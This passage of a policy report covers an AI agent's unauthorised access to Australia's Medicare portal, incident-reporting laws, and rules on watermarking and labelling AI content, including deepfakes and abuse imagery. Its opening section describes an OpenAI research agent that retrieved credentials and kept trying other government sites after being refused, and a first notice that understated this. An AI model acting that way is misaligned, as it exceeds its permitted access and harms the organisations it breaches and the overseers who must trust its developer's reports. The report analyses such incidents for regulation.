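| **15 September** | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| **19 September** | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It found the breach only because another incident in July led it to review billions of past runs. It then took about four more weeks to tell the agency. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

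The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI said in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys, but later that month it said publicly that the model had retrieved some. An agency that relied on the email might have left those credentials unchanged. OpenAI has found no sign that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

### Two things to repair

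Services Australia had to close the flaw in its portal regardless of who had used it, but doing so would not have stopped the agent from trying elsewhere. According to Information Age, the agent turned to the Medicare portal after it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

Only OpenAI could stop the agent itself. It has since added network restrictions and expanded its monitoring of internal research. It could also search its records for other affected organisations, and it found activity on three more Australian government sites. Not all of that activity was a breach. For example, the data its agents downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already.

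Knowing that an AI agent was responsible also changed what the government had to do. Officials had to find out whether the developer was still running the agent, why it had gone wrong and whether the same model was about to go on sale, rather than consider sanctions. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

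This case therefore passes the separation test easily. OpenAI had the records, so it needed no detector or watermark to establish origin. The case fails the timing test because OpenAI did not look at the records for weeks and was then slow to share what it found.

### Why regulators need to count these cases

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor. If each victim of a small incident only fixes its own server, nobody learns that the incidents share a cause.

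Suppose one agent run in 100 million goes wrong in this way. A developer with two billion runs would cause about 20 incidents, but they may be spread across 20 organisations that each see one odd visitor. A regulator with all 20 reports could find that the same model was involved each time, and that it kept looking for a way in whenever a site refused it. The regulator could then require the developer to fix the model before it got into a more dangerous system than a statistics portal.

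Such reports would also improve the figures that other policies depend on. The FBI's AI category relies on what victims notice, but a provider can recognise that its model was used when the victim can't. A useful report would include the model and version, the task, the access the model had, and when the provider discovered the misuse. It would also need updating, as the question of the credentials shows.

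### What the law requires

Some reporting duties already exist. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an authority.

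Both laws define these incidents mainly by how much harm they do or threaten. The Medicare breach injured nobody and disrupted no essential service, so it would probably have fallen outside both. A high threshold makes sense for many kinds of report, but it excludes near misses, which a regulator could learn from with the least harm done. For near misses, the better trigger for a report is an AI system acting without authorisation, even if it does little damage.

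The Australian government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). One is to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents involving AI agents. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that a new regulator could penalise companies that did not notify it quickly.

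Two of the recommendations could work against each other. One is to explore legal protection for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. Another is to consider a criminal offence for a developer that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The threat of prosecution gives a company a reason to build safer agents, but also a reason not to search old logs too carefully. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through such a search. One solution would be to protect prompt and complete reports and punish concealment, so that a company is always safer searching its logs than not.

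### What provider records miss

An open-weight model running on an attacker's own computer leaves no records with its maker. Many people instead run such models through a hosting company, which may have logs. Google's November 2025 report described a Russian military group whose malicious software queried an open-weight model through a hosting service. The host could have closed that account even though the model's developer could not.

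When an attacker uses several services, each provider sees only part of the pattern. In the earlier example, an attacker who sent 200 requests to one provider had a 97% chance of reaching five flags. If the attacker splits those requests equally among four providers, the chance that at least one of them records five flags falls to about 35%. Sharing information would restore much of the providers' ability to detect the attacker, but honest users wrongly suspected by one company could then come under suspicion at the others.

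The records are also sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health and their employers' secrets. A government that can demand the logs could use them to find a dissident as easily as a spy. Deleting records quickly limits that danger but also limits investigations. OpenAI may have taken 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and a provider that deleted customers' conversations after 30 days would no longer have the relevant ones by then. The records of that breach came from OpenAI's own internal runs, so keeping them longer would have put far less private information at risk than keeping customers' conversations. Providers could reasonably keep logs of their own agents for years while deleting most customers' conversations much sooner.

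Finally, providers decide what the public learns. Anthropic describes the cases in its 2026 report as notable rather than typical, and the 832 accounts were ones it had enough detail to classify, so neither can show how common misuse is. OpenAI published six incidents in September under its own disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It also set up a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It disclosed four more incidents in October. OpenAI rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

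An AI company's statement that it found no misuse is hard to verify. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a parliamentary hearing at which Anthropic said it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. Anthropic holds those transcripts, so the committee would have needed its cooperation to check.

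## What origin rules require, cost and displace

Companies first adopted many of the marks and labels described above voluntarily, but laws in the EU, California and China now require some of them. These laws mostly bind companies and publishers that intend to obey them. Critics argue that the laws also draw money and attention away from harm-based controls, though nobody appears to have measured whether they do.

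### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides the work between providers and "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system for professional purposes. This is a summary of the duties most relevant here, from the European Commission's *Article 50*:

| Who | Duty | Main exemption |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider of a chatbot or agent** | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | When it is obvious |
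| **Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video** | Mark the output so that software can read the mark and identify the content as AI-made | Standard editing, or changes that do not substantially alter what the user supplied |
| **Deployer of a deepfake** | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet notice |
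| **Deployer who publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest** | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it |

All four duties have exceptions for certain law enforcement uses. Deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools, no later than when they first see or hear the content.

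The hidden mark has to be effective, robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may take its cost into account. The Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the marking duty does not cover source code, so the law does not help identify malicious programs written by AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, says that correcting grammar is exempt but translating is not. The duty would therefore cover the Polish researcher's translated article in the earlier example.

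The Act does not cover personal use, so someone who makes a deepfake for private reasons and posts it on social media has no duty to label it. Someone who regularly earns money from making deepfakes does count as a deployer. A professional scammer who clones a daughter's voice to fake her kidnapping would therefore seem to have a legal duty to disclose at the start of the call that the voice is artificial. The company that sells the cloning software is more likely to comply with the Act than the scammer is.

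Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. The other duties had no grace period, and nobody has to label content from before August. A company that fails to mark its output can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

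National authorities will do most of the enforcement. Poland's began work on 28 October and was the first in the EU to be fully set up, according to 凤凰网科技's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Officials are still drafting common technical standards for the marks.

### The EU code, California and China

Article 50 doesn't specify a technique, but a voluntary code of practice does. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. About half were small and recent companies, but the European Commission also lists Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft as signatories. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to convince national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

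For most content that people share online, the code requires both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text under 200 tokens, which includes many scam messages, needs no mark. Signatories must also offer free detection, although they may restrict text detectors to experts for now. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together.

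California's AI Transparency Act and China's labelling measures pursue similar aims by different means:

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | August 2026 | August 2026, after a delay | September 2025 |
| **Providers covered** | All, with exemptions | Those with over a million monthly users | Those offering services to the public in China |
| **Content** | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
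| **Hidden mark** | Required | Required | Required in the file's metadata |
| **Visible notice** | Required from deployers in some cases | Providers must offer users the option | Required from providers where content could confuse the public |
| **Platforms** | No duty in Article 50 to read marks | Must show origin data from 2027 | Must check for marks and label posts |

Platforms often ignore marks, and China's rules address this problem most directly. A platform there must label a post as AI-generated if it finds the hidden mark. If it finds no mark, it must label the post "possibly" AI-generated when the user declares the use of AI, and "suspected" when it detects only other traces of AI. Three labels show uncertainty better than one would, but the "suspected" label depends on detectors that can mistake human work for AI output.

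The Chinese measures also let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months. An investigator could find that record more useful than the label would have been.

In the EU, a platform can show a video without any notice to viewers, even if the provider has marked it perfectly. California's law will extend to large platforms in 2027. In 2028 it will extend to makers of cameras and other recording devices, who must give users the option to add origin data to real recordings.

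### What 43 bills and laws asked for

Fábrega and colleagues examined 43 US and EU legislative documents from 2022 to the start of January 2025. Only seven had become law, including the EU's AI Act and California's Transparency Act. Most of the others had expired at the end of a legislative session, so the study is better evidence of what legislators wanted than of what companies must do.

Legislators worried most about elections. Of the 43 documents, 23 dealt with specific uses of AI, and 17 covered political communications or advertising. Other concerns included misinformation and intimate images shared without consent. A typical bill would have required a campaign to disclose its use of AI in an advert. It would not have covered misleading edits made without AI, though these were far more common in the 2024 American election.

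Several bills demanded things that the technology can't do, or that would have had odd results:

- **Marking everything.** All the bills that placed the duty on providers set broad requirements for model outputs. Read literally, some would require a watermark in a one-letter answer.
- **Too much information.** Some bills wanted the date and time of creation in the mark. Identifying one minute in a year takes about 20 bits, while a text watermark can usually carry only a few.
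- **No means of detection.** Only two of the 14 bills that required hidden marks mentioned how anyone would detect them. A mark that nobody could read might have satisfied the other 12.
- **Permanent marks.** Seven bills banned removing a disclosure. Ordinary image compression can remove a watermark, and researchers have to remove watermarks to test them, but only one of the seven limited the ban to people who meant to conceal the use of AI.

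A Pennsylvania bill would have required a visible mark covering 30% of an image, at no less than 50% opacity. The mark would be easy to detect, but it would also spoil the picture.

Seventeen documents applied to any use of AI, however small, which could include a phone's automatic brightness correction. Ten others covered only content that could pass for real. This limit excludes trivial edits, but as Fábrega and colleagues point out, it also excludes sexual images that are obviously fake and still cause serious harm.

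### Intimate images and consent

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". If the victim is an adult, the maximum sentence is two years in prison in both cases. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. A moderator who gets a request doesn't need to establish whether AI was involved.

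The law distinguishes real images from forgeries in some places. For a real image of an adult, prosecutors have to show that the person could reasonably expect privacy when it was taken or obtained, while for a forgery they have to show that the person did not consent to its publication. The maximum sentence for threatening to publish a forgery of an adult is 18 months, compared with two years for a real image. These differences affect the trial, but the victim can get either kind of image taken down in the same way.

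A label would do little for a student whose classmate posts a fake nude of her, because, as Lisinska argued, such a picture humiliates its subject even when everyone can see that it is fake. Her complaint is that someone used her body and face without permission, and a label only indicates whether the picture is a real photograph.

The Take It Down Act may not cover labelled images, because it defines a forgery as one that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real image. A defendant might argue that a prominent label makes the difference clear. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill on victims' lawsuits that the US Senate passed in January 2026, avoids this problem by covering forgeries even if they are labelled as inauthentic.

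Since 2 December the EU has also banned AI systems designed to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as other systems that can easily produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this material as "sexual violence and abuse". A "nudification" app that watermarked every picture could satisfy the marking duty in Article 50 and still be illegal. The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to mark content.

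Like a consent check in voice-cloning software, this ban restricts the supply of a tool, so nobody has to detect AI in a finished picture. But the Act exempts personal use, so the ban applies to the company behind the app, not to the classmate who uses it. Dealing with him is left to criminal law. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to share certain sexual images, including manipulated ones, without consent.

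### When police must find a child

Police who find sexual images of children need to know whether AI generated them, because a real photograph may mean there is a child to find. Investigators search such pictures for clues to the child's location, such as a school uniform or the view from a window. If software generated the whole scene, that search wastes time they could have spent on another child.

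An AI-generated image can still have a real victim. Offenders use AI to alter ordinary photographs of real children, or to make new images of a child whose abuse someone recorded years ago. Police may need to protect a child in an altered photograph from someone nearby, while the child in the older recordings may already be safe. They need to know whether the image shows a real child and whether the abuse in it took place, and an AI detector can provide only part of that information.

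A detector could still help police decide which images to examine first. Suppose they have 1,000 unidentified images, 700 showing real abuse and 300 wholly synthetic, and time to examine 500. The detector catches 90% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 2% of the real ones.

| How police choose 500 images | Real images examined |
|---|---|
| **At random** | 350 |
| **Unflagged images first** | About 479 |

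The detector would let police examine 129 more real images with the same staff. But it would also wrongly flag 14 real images as fake. Police should therefore put flagged images later in the queue instead of discarding them, because failing to look for a real child is much worse than spending a day on a fake.

Police should be just as careful with watermarks. Fábrega and colleagues warn that attackers can forge most current watermarks. An offender could add one to a photograph of real abuse, hoping investigators would dismiss it as AI-generated.

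The need to sort images is growing. In 2024 the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports from technology companies, received 20.5 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation. About 67,000 of them (0.3%) involved generative AI, up from 4,700 the year before, and that number has risen sharply since.

### What origin rules cost

Supporters of marking often reply to critics that it is cheap. That is true of adding the mark, but an origin rule has other costs, and different people pay them:

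| Cost | Who bears it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| **Adding the mark** | Providers | A small amount of computing |
| **Detection** | Providers | A free service that has to keep working |
| **Compliance** | Providers and publishers | Legal advice, records and staff training |
| **Moderation** | Platforms | Reading marks, showing labels and handling disputes |
| **False accusations** | The people accused | Lost grades, work or reputation |
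| **Political attention** | Legislators and the public | Time that could go to other measures |

Watermarking had little effect on quality in Google DeepMind's test. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that experts have rejected claims that watermarks make AI writing worse.

Detection is a longer commitment because, under the EU code, a company can retire a detector only if it provides a replacement that works at least as well and still reads the older marks. The company also has to protect the privacy of anything people upload for checking. A large provider can easily meet these requirements, but they may be a burden for a start-up with five employees. Article 50 allows for such differences by letting providers consider cost, and the code lets small providers charge high-volume users for detection.

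Marking can also drive customers away. Fábrega and colleagues cite a survey in which 30% of users said they would turn away from ChatGPT if it watermarked its text. A law reduces this problem because it binds competitors too. That is a good argument for making marking compulsory, if marking is worth doing.

There seems to be no public total for what companies spend to comply with Article 50. Frontier Economics put the extra spending under the British fraud refund rule at tens of millions of pounds a year, so harm-based controls aren't cheap either. False accusations are even harder to count, because company accounts don't record harms such as a student's lost grade.

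### Whether these rules divert resources

An origin rule diverts resources from preventing harm only if they would otherwise have been used for that purpose. Suppose a platform has 100 moderators who each remove five harmful posts a day. If it moves ten of them to disputes about AI labels, where each removes only one harmful post a day, the daily total falls from 500 to 460. If it instead hires ten extra people for the disputes, it spends more money, but the total rises to 510.

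No published study seems to have made this comparison with real staffing figures. A platform could supply those figures by publishing the hours its moderators spent on AI labels and on reports of harm, before and after August 2026. Until one does, the best evidence comes from looking at who does each job.

In much of fraud prevention, biosecurity and cybersecurity, different people do the work of preventing harm and of labelling AI output. The bank employee who questions a suspicious payment, the reviewer at a DNA supplier and the volunteer who fixes curl do not add watermarks to chatbot text, so cancelling Article 50 would not give any of them more time.

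Diversion is more likely where one team does both jobs, as at a platform, a national AI authority or an AI company's safety department. Even there, the law can limit it. The EU's AI Office, which supervises some of the largest systems, can now recover the full cost of its supervision and enforcement from a company that breaks the rules, so such cases need not reduce its budget for other work. Trained investigators may still be scarce.

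The EU regulation that gave existing systems four more months to start marking also postponed the AI Act's main rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. The EU said it delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and nothing in the regulation suggests that work on marking caused the delay.

Political attention is the hardest resource to measure. Fábrega and colleagues found their 43 documents, 17 of them about elections, by searching for terms such as "watermark", "deepfakes" and "disclosure", so their collection can't show how much time legislators spent on origin compared with fraud or software security. None of the ten US federal bills in the collection became law, but Congress passed the Take It Down Act a few months after the period they studied. The EU put its ban on nudification tools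 and its new deadline for marking in the same regulation. In both places, interest in labels did not prevent a law against the harm, though it might have delayed one.

The two kinds of control can also support each other. A mark can help police sort images, and a provider's records can lead to an account that a bank or a court can act on. The risk of diversion is greatest when a government relies on marking alone to address fraud or election interference.

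Many origin rules have aims besides preventing harm. The Commission wants people to know when they are dealing with an AI so that they can decide how far to trust it. Some readers want to know whether a person wrote what they are reading, much as shoppers want to know where their food comes from. A label on a teacher's harmless AI animation serves that purpose. Regulators could test whether the rules achieve this by asking viewers whether they noticed and understood the label, rather than by counting the frauds the rules prevent.
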